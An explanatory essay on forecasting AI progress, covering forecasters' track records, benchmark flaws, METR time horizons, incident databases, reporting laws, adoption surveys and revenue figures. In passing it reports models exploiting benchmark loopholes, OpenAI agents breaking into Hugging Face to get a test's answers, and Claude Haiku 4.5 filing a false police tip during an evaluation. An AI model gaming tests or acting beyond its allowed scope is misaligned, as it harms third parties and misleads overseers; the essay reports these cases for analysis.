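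Cotra's scorecards are more useful because she gives medians, ranges or probabilities. They also show why a forecaster's errors are hard to judge without seeing other people's. In her review of 2025 on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated every benchmark except FrontierMath and had forecast $17 billion in revenue when the actual figure was about $30 billion. She still came third in the AI Digest survey, because most other people's errors were worse.

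For 2026 Cotra paired an easier task with a harder one in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about 20% for each harder one. In August, in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored all ten with the help of two AI models, Fable and Sol:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Done | Not yet |
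| Organising events | Unclear | Not yet |
| Making videos | Not yet, but on track | Not yet |
| Designing games | Probably done | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Done | Disputed |

The dispute in mathematics was over her prediction that AI probably wouldn't write a paper fit for a leading journal. AI systems had proved results on more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the systems couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper. The two models also gave different answers about whether an AI had already organised a child's birthday party from start to finish.

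Ten forecasts are too few to test her calibration. If each of the five easier tasks independently had an 80% chance of success, all five would succeed about a third of the time. She concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but this was a judgement, because yes-or-no forecasts for a single date can't measure pace. She also noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

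### Errors that recur

Experts and superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress in 2021, in 2022 and in LEAP, but people who follow AI closely did not always. The clearest comparison is on FrontierMath. Around New Year 2025, AI Digest's respondents gave a median forecast of 40% for the record score at the end of that year, and the actual record was 40.7%. More than seven months later, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and was still more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. By September 2026 the record was 94%. The benchmark was equally predictable for both groups, and the later group had more data.

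Some forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion. Underestimating revenue is the most consistent error among recent forecasts, although forecasts in the earlier Metaculus tournament showed no clear bias on economic questions.

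The gap between superforecasters and experts has been less stable. In 2022, superforecasters were much more sceptical about AI than experts were, and in LEAP's fourth wave they still tended to predict less progress where the groups disagreed. By the eighth wave, their median forecast for when AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

Nardo (2026) writes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who forecast AI have done much better on capabilities than on politics, the economy and culture. AI Digest's results partly support this, since forecasts were good for most benchmarks but poor for revenue and public concern. The State of AI Report also did better on research (63%) than on geopolitics (38%), with half credit for partial hits, but the geopolitical figure comes from only four predictions. The 2022 tournament doesn't fit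 the pattern, because benchmarks were among the things its participants misjudged most. Nardo attributes the good record to people who took trend lines seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction, which most of the tournament's participants evidently did not do.

### Whether anyone beat the trend

The best direct evidence is from the 2022 tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' forecasts with a no-change forecast and an extension of the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but not that it beat the trend extension. These results cover all 38 questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, so they may not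 hold for AI benchmarks alone.

LEAP's question about the METR time horizon allows a rough comparison for AI. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. At that rate, a record of 1.5 hours on 20 April would reach about 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of December. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of about seven months and is in effect a forecast of a slowdown to roughly the average pace since 2019. Todd forecast 6 hours, close to the recent trend, and in October that seemed on track.

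Assuming that the trend would continue could therefore produce at least two different forecasts in 2026, and choosing between them mattered more than any other judgement. Cotra's January median of 24 hours was a compromise. The pace from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% time horizon of just under 20 hours, and she added only a few hours in case growth had sped up. Todd had also compromised in earlier forecasts, often settling halfway between the old trend and the new one.

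He had also misread how benchmark scores grow. On a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and found his later forecasts more accurate. Todd's experience encouragingly suggests that feedback can help, but he chose and scored the few forecasts himself, in a period when raising almost any AI forecast would have improved it.

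## Benchmark scores as things to forecast

A trend forecast depends on the quality of the measurements behind it. Climatologists can compare this July with one fifty years ago because people read similar thermometers in a similar way both times. To provide such a series, a benchmark would need to keep the same tasks, with correct answers and fixed test conditions. It would also need prompt results for every leading model, and tasks hard enough that scores could still rise. AI benchmarks seldom meet all these conditions for long.

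### Faults in the instrument

The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems, of which 5 to 10% are probably flawed, according to Epoch AI. If the flawed problems can't be solved, the highest achievable score is between 90 and 95%. Epoch AI also found that the many models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems, though no single model scored that high. The 87% figure is a less firm limit, because a better model may solve problems that all earlier models failed to solve.

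Flawed tasks can also make scores too high. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. Its reviewers still look for attempts in which a model exploited a loophole and rescore them, so its results depend partly on human judgement.

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model may then recall a solution instead of working it out. Maintainers can reduce the risk by keeping tasks secret, and METR (2026) has made only about 15% of its tasks public. But developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without seeing the answers because, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) points out, benchmarks are cheap enough to run regularly during development.

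*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of such tuning by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers publish their results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models looked two or three months more advanced on the first group. This is weak evidence of tuning, because random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. However, an average over many models could hide heavy tuning by one company. Steady contamination needn't make a forecast of the score itself less accurate, because its effect is already part of the trend. The forecast goes wrong when the maintainers replace the leaked questions and the scores drop.

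A score also depends on the prompt, the computing budget and the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. The record score can therefore rise because someone wrote a better scaffold for an old model, so a forecast question has to specify whether such a gain counts.

The record also depends on which models someone has tested. In summer 2026, METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and gaps like these can look like a plateau. Scores may also be corrected late. Epoch AI changed the OSWorld result for 2025 from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis of the AI Digest survey. The correction doubled the error of the median forecast, which was 60%.

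New versions of a benchmark can change even the estimated growth rate. METR's January revision cut the time horizon's estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from tenfold to seventeenfold. The growth rate barely changed when ErnestScribbler varied the human completion times, but it is evidently more sensitive to a change of tasks. Maintainers could reduce this problem by running several models on both versions, so that forecasters can see how much of a jump comes from the revision.

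### Extrapolating a score that can't pass 100%

Suppose a record rises from 20% to 60% in a year. A straight line would reach 100% a year later and 140% the year after. Forecasters can avoid impossible scores by extrapolating on the logit scale:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of solving a task. When the score rises from 20% to 60%, the odds grow sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5. An equal step on the logit scale multiplies the odds by six again, to 9, which is a score of 90%.

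| Year | Straight line | Equal logit steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 90% |
| 4 | 140% | 98% |

Forecasters can set their ranges on the same scale. For a central forecast of 90%, one unit either side gives a range from 77% to 96%. The range extends further below the forecast than above it, as it should near a ceiling.

The method fails if the ceiling is wrong. If only 90% of the tasks are solvable, the forecaster should first divide each score by 0.9, and the forecast for year 3 falls from 90% to 84%. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor above zero, because a model that guesses among four options scores 25%. To correct for both, a forecaster can replace p with (p − floor) / (ceiling − floor), but the ceiling is usually uncertain until scores get close to it.

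Very low scores are also a poor starting point for extrapolation. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, a score of 2% means four solved tasks, and the standard error on the logit scale is about 0.5, compared with about 0.14 at a score of 50%. A forecaster who draws a line through two early scores may be extrapolating from one or two lucky solutions. Progress can also stall halfway if a benchmark contains many easy tasks and many very hard ones but few in between.

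Extrapolating a trend gives poor forecasts on any scale if the pace changes. The record on FrontierMath rose from 24% in December 2024 to 40.7% a year later. Continuing at the same rate would have taken it to 53% by September 2026 on a linear scale, or 55% on a logit scale. The actual record was 94%.

### Short lives and the Remote Labor Index

Most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, according to Ho and colleagues. For example, a quarterly challenge that began forecasting FrontierMath in December 2024 would have finished only seven rounds before the benchmark stopped being informative, and forecasters would have needed the first few to estimate a trend. ECMWF, by contrast, can compare its forecast scores for the same quantity back to 1981.

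The Remote Labor Index began with more room for improvement. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

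Another equal step on the logit scale would take the record to 95% by December 2027, whereas a straight line gives 80%. The logit forecast is higher because the score has just reached the middle of the range, where a logit step adds the most percentage points. But the forecast depends heavily on one AI model's score. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%, and if 21% had been the record, the same method would have forecast 73%.

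The highest achievable score is also unknown, because judges might not always rate a second competent professional's work as highly as the first's. If it were 80%, the forecast for December 2027 would be 78% instead of 95%.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Researchers can get a longer series by joining benchmarks that overlap in time. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark, and relate them to scores with one formula:

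score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope a is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer to each other in difficulty.

In an invented example of how benchmarks are joined, benchmark A has a difficulty of 0, and benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 73% on A, which gives it a capability of 1. It scores only 27% on B, so B's difficulty must be 2. Because X was tested on both, the two difficulties are on the same scale. Model Y arrives later, when nobody runs A any more, and scores 50% on B. Its capability is therefore 2, and it would probably have scored 88% on A.

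The researchers estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models link the benchmarks only weakly. Since the formula fixes only relative positions, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a continuously updated version of the same method with different units.

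The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Claude models, for example, do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark about recognising places in images. The formula still explained about 86% of the variation in scores in cross-validation, which hides some of the data and predicts it from the rest, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This is easier than forecasting, because the hidden scores belong to models whose other results are already known.

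A real forecast also requires extrapolating capability. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year from 2023 to 2025. Suppose a new benchmark has a difficulty of 3.2 and a slope of 2. A model at GPT-5's level would score 25%, and at that pace the best score would reach 50% after one year and 75% after two. The method can therefore produce a forecast for a benchmark that has almost no history. However, Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet. If so, forecasts based on those estimates would be too low.

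The estimated trend also depends on the starting year. If the data go back to 2019, it is only 0.42 units a year. If the line is allowed to bend once, the slope after spring 2024 is 0.69 units a year. Extrapolating the trend is a method that needs many tests. Ho and colleagues ran one, using the trend as it stood in September 2024, and found that it slightly underestimated the following year. They deliberately picked a difficult date, just before companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

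They also used simulated data to test how quickly the method would detect a sudden acceleration. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Because false alarms are this common, forecasters should look for the same change in other measurements before relying on the doubling that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic's models on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

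An index like this is also awkward as a forecasting target, because each new benchmark or score can change the estimates for old models. The scale may shift between a forecast made in January and its check in December. Organisers would need to store the index as it stood on the day of the forecast, or ask forecasters to predict the underlying benchmark scores instead.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

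METR's scale has a more intuitive unit, human working time, but it takes more work to measure. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, typically about four times, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian report that the set in use until mid-2026 had 228 tasks. For 29% of them, METR used an expert's figure because there was no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded. An AI system then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits the curve of success against task length.

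Ignoring failed human attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the time horizons rose by 28–47%.

According to METR, the confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, so a reported four hours could be anywhere from two to eight. Much of this uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set. The choice of tasks affects all models similarly, so the difference between two models is usually more certain than either model's value.

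The intervals leave out uncertainty about the shape of the curve. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. This matters for questions like LEAP's about the 80% horizon. With a different curve, the record of 3 hours 6 minutes that METR published in May might have been about six hours, and the median forecast of 3.4 hours for December would already have been far too low.

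Nguyen and Fithian's analysis raises doubts about using human time as the unit of difficulty. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their more flexible model predicted held-out successes and failures better under proper scoring rules. Between GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025, new models were moving through this range, so a trend fitted to those years may exaggerate how fast the underlying ability was growing.

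The tasks are also now too easy to measure current models well. None of the roughly 230 tasks took people more than 30 hours, and only 19 were thought to take more than eight. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 at least some of the time. METR enlarged the task set in January 2026 and described it as nearly saturated in February (METR, 2026).

No new points appeared on the chart between May and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would have more than tripled between May and November. Adding longer tasks solves the problem only for a while, and longer tasks are expensive to time. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take up to 160 hours of professional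 work, so METR may have to rely more on estimates as tasks get longer.

### From scores to useful work

Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program can mark. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. The kinds of task that are easiest to benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train models on, so benchmark scores tend to improve faster than models' ability at other work.

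Several tests suggest that benchmark scores can overstate how well AI models do real work. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In the November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its Capabilities Index.

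Naam argues that the gap is widening. For 1 September 2026, he extrapolated an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmarks. OpenAI's figure for its own internal work was about 12 minutes, and it had grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolations implied. Naam discusses objections, including that the capability index may be the wrong basis for the comparison and that some of the workplace tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks would lower any model's success rate, which matters most at a threshold as high as 80%.

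Other evidence shows benchmark gains carrying over to practical work. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients had paid for, and its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% while scores on conventional benchmarks were also rising. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment in which people were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, and a script's running time is easy to measure, so the result is weak evidence about work that requires more judgement.

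Better scores therefore probably mean more useful models, but nobody has found a stable rate for converting scores into usefulness. A forecaster who wants to know how much work AI will do should forecast a measure of that work directly. METR's experiment could provide one if the organisers repeated it with each new model and fresh participants. It would measure time saved, which, unlike a benchmark score, does not reach its maximum when a model completes every task on a list. The organisers would have to keep the experiment's task out of the models' training data.

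## Incidents, adoption and revenue as things to forecast

People who count incidents have to wait until somebody notices a harm and writes about it, whereas benchmark maintainers choose their own tasks and can run a test whenever a new model comes out. A forecast of incident totals is therefore partly a forecast of what journalists, companies and victims will report.

### What counts as one incident

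The AI Incident Database is a public archive that human editors build from news articles, court filings and similar documents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important role. Editors must identify a specific event and judge that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the system. A chatbot's wrong answer is usually not an incident if nobody relies on it, but an invented legal citation becomes one when a lawyer files it in court. A near harm counts if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice.

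The AI Incident Database gives each event one record, even if many articles describe it. In 2024 it held over 750 incidents based on more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), so a count of articles would have been about four times as high. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the editors add the regulator's notice to the existing record. Other cases require more judgement. A scam campaign with hundreds of fake videos can be a single incident, but editors may also create a separate record for one video if it has its own victim, date or consequences.

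The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates most of this work. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor starts from a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. The models label each article, and an event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model merges events that appear to be the same.

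The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days. Later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a lawsuit two months after an accident could add a second incident to the OECD's count but not to the AI Incident Database's. The OECD also gives two different averages for the monitor, about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and about 30 in another. A forecaster's starting estimate would therefore be about 3,700 or 11,000 a year, depending on which average they used. The OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older cases, which can change past totals.

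### Why the count rises

The number of recorded incidents is roughly the product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per unit of use × share of harms that someone records

Suppose that in one year people use AI 50% more, each hour of use becomes 20% less likely to cause harm, and the share of harms that reach the database doubles from 10% to 20%. The number of recorded incidents grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 2.4, even though each hour of use has become safer. A newspaper could report this as a surge in AI accidents. The number could also fall because editors had less time or journalists lost interest.

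A forecaster can extrapolate the total without knowing which factor caused the growth, and may do well for a while. But not every factor will keep growing. The share of incidents that gets recorded cannot exceed 100%, for example, whereas use could keep rising for years. A forecaster who mistakes better reporting for more harm will probably expect the rise to last longer than it does.

Atherton and McGregor warn that the database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English. Harms inside private organisations are more likely to be missing. For a forecast of change, these biases matter mainly if they vary over time, which can happen when a famous incident leads journalists to look for similar ones for months afterwards.

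### Laws that require reports

Reporting laws could capture incidents that journalists never hear about. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Companies that decline to sign the code, such as Meta, must show that they comply in other ways (METR, 2026). A separate article covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act doesn't require the authorities to publish any of these reports.

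California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services after discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reports about smaller models are voluntary. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, so the public will get only a yearly summary with anonymised totals, starting on 1 January 2027. California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists none filed so far.

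The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four cases:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

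In July 2026, in one of the year's best-known AI incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. LawAI, a legal research group, finds it far from clear whether the attack had to be reported under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

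OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If legislators widen the definition of an incident, the official count will rise even if incidents don't become more common. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will add another source of incident reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe one has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

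Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect incidents like the July attack to become more frequent as models improve. Forecasters can't use California's summaries to check this, because the summaries will appear only once a year and the first few could report no incidents if the threshold stays where it is.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had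 never reached them.

Anthropic published its account on 9 October, 83 days after the event. Anyone who checked a forecast of the number of incidents from July to September on 1 October would have missed this one. The AI Incident Database dates records by when the event happened, so its editors would add the case to the third quarter. The OECD's monitor works from the latest news and would probably pick it up in October. The same false tip could therefore count towards different quarters in the two collections.

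It is also debatable whether the case counts as an incident. The database normally excludes errors that stay inside a test, but this test reached a real police website. The spam label, which was outside the AI system, may have prevented harm, and that would make the case a near miss. An editor could also decide that one ignored web form is too minor to record.

The police confirmed this case publicly, but many others remain anonymous. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action on real websites without naming the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That may be sensible, but an editor can't easily tell whether a later news story describes one of the same events.

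### Estimating the reports still to come

Epidemiologists have a similar problem, because patients who fell ill last week may not appear in the data until next month. Epidemiologists who know how long reports usually take can estimate the final number of cases from the early reports. Suppose 40% of AI incidents usually reach a database within a month, and the database has received 20 reports of August incidents by the end of September. The estimate for August is 20 / 0.4 = 50 incidents.

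The 40% has to come from earlier months. This invented table shows the cumulative number of reports about each month's incidents, assuming that none arrive after three months:

| Month of incident | Within one month | Within two months | Within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 16 | 28 | 40 |
| July | 18 | 31 | not yet known |
| August | 20 | not yet known | not yet known |

For June and July together, the number of reports rose from 34 after one month to 59 after two, a factor of 1.74. For June, it rose from 28 after two months to 40 after three, a factor of 1.43. Multiplying July's 31 by the second factor gives about 44, and multiplying August's 20 by both gives about 50. Incidents were probably increasing, but a forecaster who looked only at the raw totals of 40, 31 and 20 would think they were falling quickly.

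Even if the 40% is exactly right, the total for August could range from roughly 35 to 70 by chance. For AI, the 40% is also open to doubt. The true total is only 33 if reporting has sped up and 60% of cases now arrive in the first month, but it is 80 if companies have become more secretive and 25% arrive. New York's 72-hour deadline could speed up some disclosures from January, and it will take many months of reports to learn by how much.

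AI incidents tend to become public in batches. Anthropic disclosed several cases on one day in October, some of them months old. Correcting for reporting delays works best with data like disease counts, where thousands of people fall ill and report separately, so their individual delays average out. When a few companies decide which incidents to disclose and when, a single decision can change the whole pattern of reports.

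The method also doesn't account for incidents that never become public. Epidemiologists can look for missed infections with blood tests or by comparing case numbers with hospital admissions and deaths, but no equivalent of a blood test exists for the harms that AI causes inside companies.

Organisers can base a fair question on an incomplete count by fixing the date on which they will read it. They might ask how many incidents dated January to March 2027 the AI Incident Database will list on 30 September, and save a copy of the database that day. Forecasters must then predict the reporting delay as well as the incidents, but everyone will agree on the answer.

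### Rates and severity

Counting aviation deaths per passenger mile accounts for the growth of air travel. By that measure, deaths have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. A similar rate for AI would separate changes in safety from growth in use, but it needs a measure of use. Miles driven would work for robotaxis. For chatbots and agents, a forecaster could divide by users, conversations, hours or the amount of text processed, and the rate can rise by one of these measures while falling by another.

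Suppose incidents rise from 100 to 150 a year while the number of users grows by 20% and the hours of use double. Incidents per user have then risen by 25%, but incidents per hour have fallen by 25%. If agents work for hours without anyone watching, incidents per hour may be the better measure, because each hour is another chance for something to go wrong. However, the figures for users and hours are held mostly by the AI companies, so outsiders would depend on them for half of the calculation.

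Grouping incidents by severity helps with the reporting problem. Journalists are much less likely to ignore a death than a chatbot that gives one customer a wrong refund. A count of incidents with at least one death, or a documented loss above $1 million, should be less sensitive to changes in reporting than a count of all incidents. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a framework from a Georgetown University research centre, separates tangible harms from intangible ones such as damage to rights, and grades each by how close it came to happening. Organisers could use these grades to count actual injuries separately from near misses.

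Raising the severity threshold for counting incidents leaves fewer events to learn from. If severe incidents average four a quarter and occur independently, any number from one to eight would be unremarkable, and a forecaster would need years to show that she had noticed a change in the rate. Catastrophes are too rare to score this way.

Losses in dollars can supplement the counts. The Forecasting Research Institute used cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. Another year of growth at that rate would bring the total to between $26 and $27 billion in 2026. The expert panel's median forecasts fall on either side of this trend, at $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI has no stake in how AI looks, but its figure covers all cybercrime, so a forecaster could predict it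 well and learn little about AI's part in it.

### How many people and businesses use AI

Surveys of AI use seem to contradict each other. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies report that AI has had some effect on their operating profit.

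The first two surveys have different denominators. The Census Bureau counts businesses, and most businesses are small. Gallup counts employees, many of whom work for large organisations. An invented economy with 100 firms shows how much difference this can make:

| | Small firms | Large firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Employees in each | 10 | 500 | |
| Firms that use AI | 18 | 7 | 25 |
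| Total employees | 900 | 5,000 | 5,900 |
| Employees of firms that use AI | 180 | 3,500 | 3,680 |

In this example, 25% of the firms use AI, but they employ 62% of the workers. If 85% of those workers use AI at least a few times a year and 25% use it daily, the shares among all workers are 53% and 16%. The three real figures can therefore all be true.

The real surveys also differ in other ways. Gallup's survey of employees includes people who work for governments and schools, whom a survey of businesses leaves out. Some employees use a chatbot on their own account without their manager knowing, so the firm may answer "no" while they answer "yes". The Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks, whereas Gallup can count someone who tried a chatbot twice last winter as a user.

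McKinsey's 37% is higher than the Census Bureau's figure for businesses that use AI at all because the two surveys cover different companies. McKinsey's respondents work disproportionately for large companies, and in the 2025 edition more than a third came from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. The "some effect" on profit that they report can also be tiny, and they estimate it themselves. The share reporting an effect was flat in 2026, so a no-change forecast would have done well.

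Adoption is much lower again when measured by work tasks. Todd put the share of tasks that AI assisted at the end of 2025 at 5.7%. A forecaster who said in 2025 that "half of the economy will use AI next year" could now cite Gallup as proof of success, and a critic could cite the Census Bureau as proof of failure.

Rewording a survey question can produce a sudden jump in a series. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, which also counts firms that use a chatbot only for marketing or bookkeeping. The reported share rose at the changeover, so anyone who fitted a trend across it would have overestimated how fast AI was spreading. As with revised benchmarks, the best remedy is to ask both the old and new questions for a while.

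Sampling error limits what forecasters can learn from a quarterly cycle. In a simple random sample of 1,000 employees, a result of 53% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If true use rises by one or two points a quarter, sampling error could hide the rise or make it look like a fall. These surveys need many thousands of respondents before a two-point miss is evidence about a forecaster's method.

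### What annualised revenue leaves out

Revenue is harder to define than it seems, because the figures that AI companies announce are usually annualised, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In a fast-growing company, that is far more than the revenue of the past year. If the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, the three companies took in about $15 billion that year.

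That is close to the $16 billion that the median respondent to the AI Digest survey had forecast for the annualised figure, but misreading of the question probably explains little of the miss. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two referred to the full year, and 22 were vague. The survey had also supplied annualised figures as a starting point, so anyone who multiplied those by an expected growth rate would have reached an annualised forecast without thinking about the definition.

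Multiplying a month's revenue by twelve also multiplies the effect of anything unusual about that month. If a company counts a $600 million annual contract entirely in December, the contract adds $7.2 billion to the annualised figure. Formal accounts would spread the contract over the year, but outsiders can't check whether an informal announcement does.

Sales through partners also make revenue harder to compare across companies. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model, and the provider keeps $20. One AI company may report $100 in revenue and another $80 for the same kind of sale. A forecast of their combined revenue then mixes two definitions, and the total can shift when customers change where they buy.

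Companies also choose when to announce figures, and they tend to do so after passing a round number or while raising money. The published figures are therefore irregularly spaced and come from good months. A forecaster can partly correct for this by naming the exact month and source in the question. Quarterly accounts are much better targets, and companies whose shares trade on US exchanges have to file them, usually within 40 to 45 days of the quarter's end. However, the accounts may not report AI separately if it is a small part of a large company.

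Even perfect accounts would measure spending rather than use. If a company halves its prices and customers use twice as much, its revenue stays the same.

### Usage data from the AI companies

AI companies can directly observe how people use their models. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, sorts samples of conversations with Claude by the occupational tasks they resemble, using a US government list of the tasks in each job. It also distinguishes conversations in which people delegate a task from those in which they work through it with the model. Surveys offer less detail because employees rarely remember exactly how they used a chatbot.

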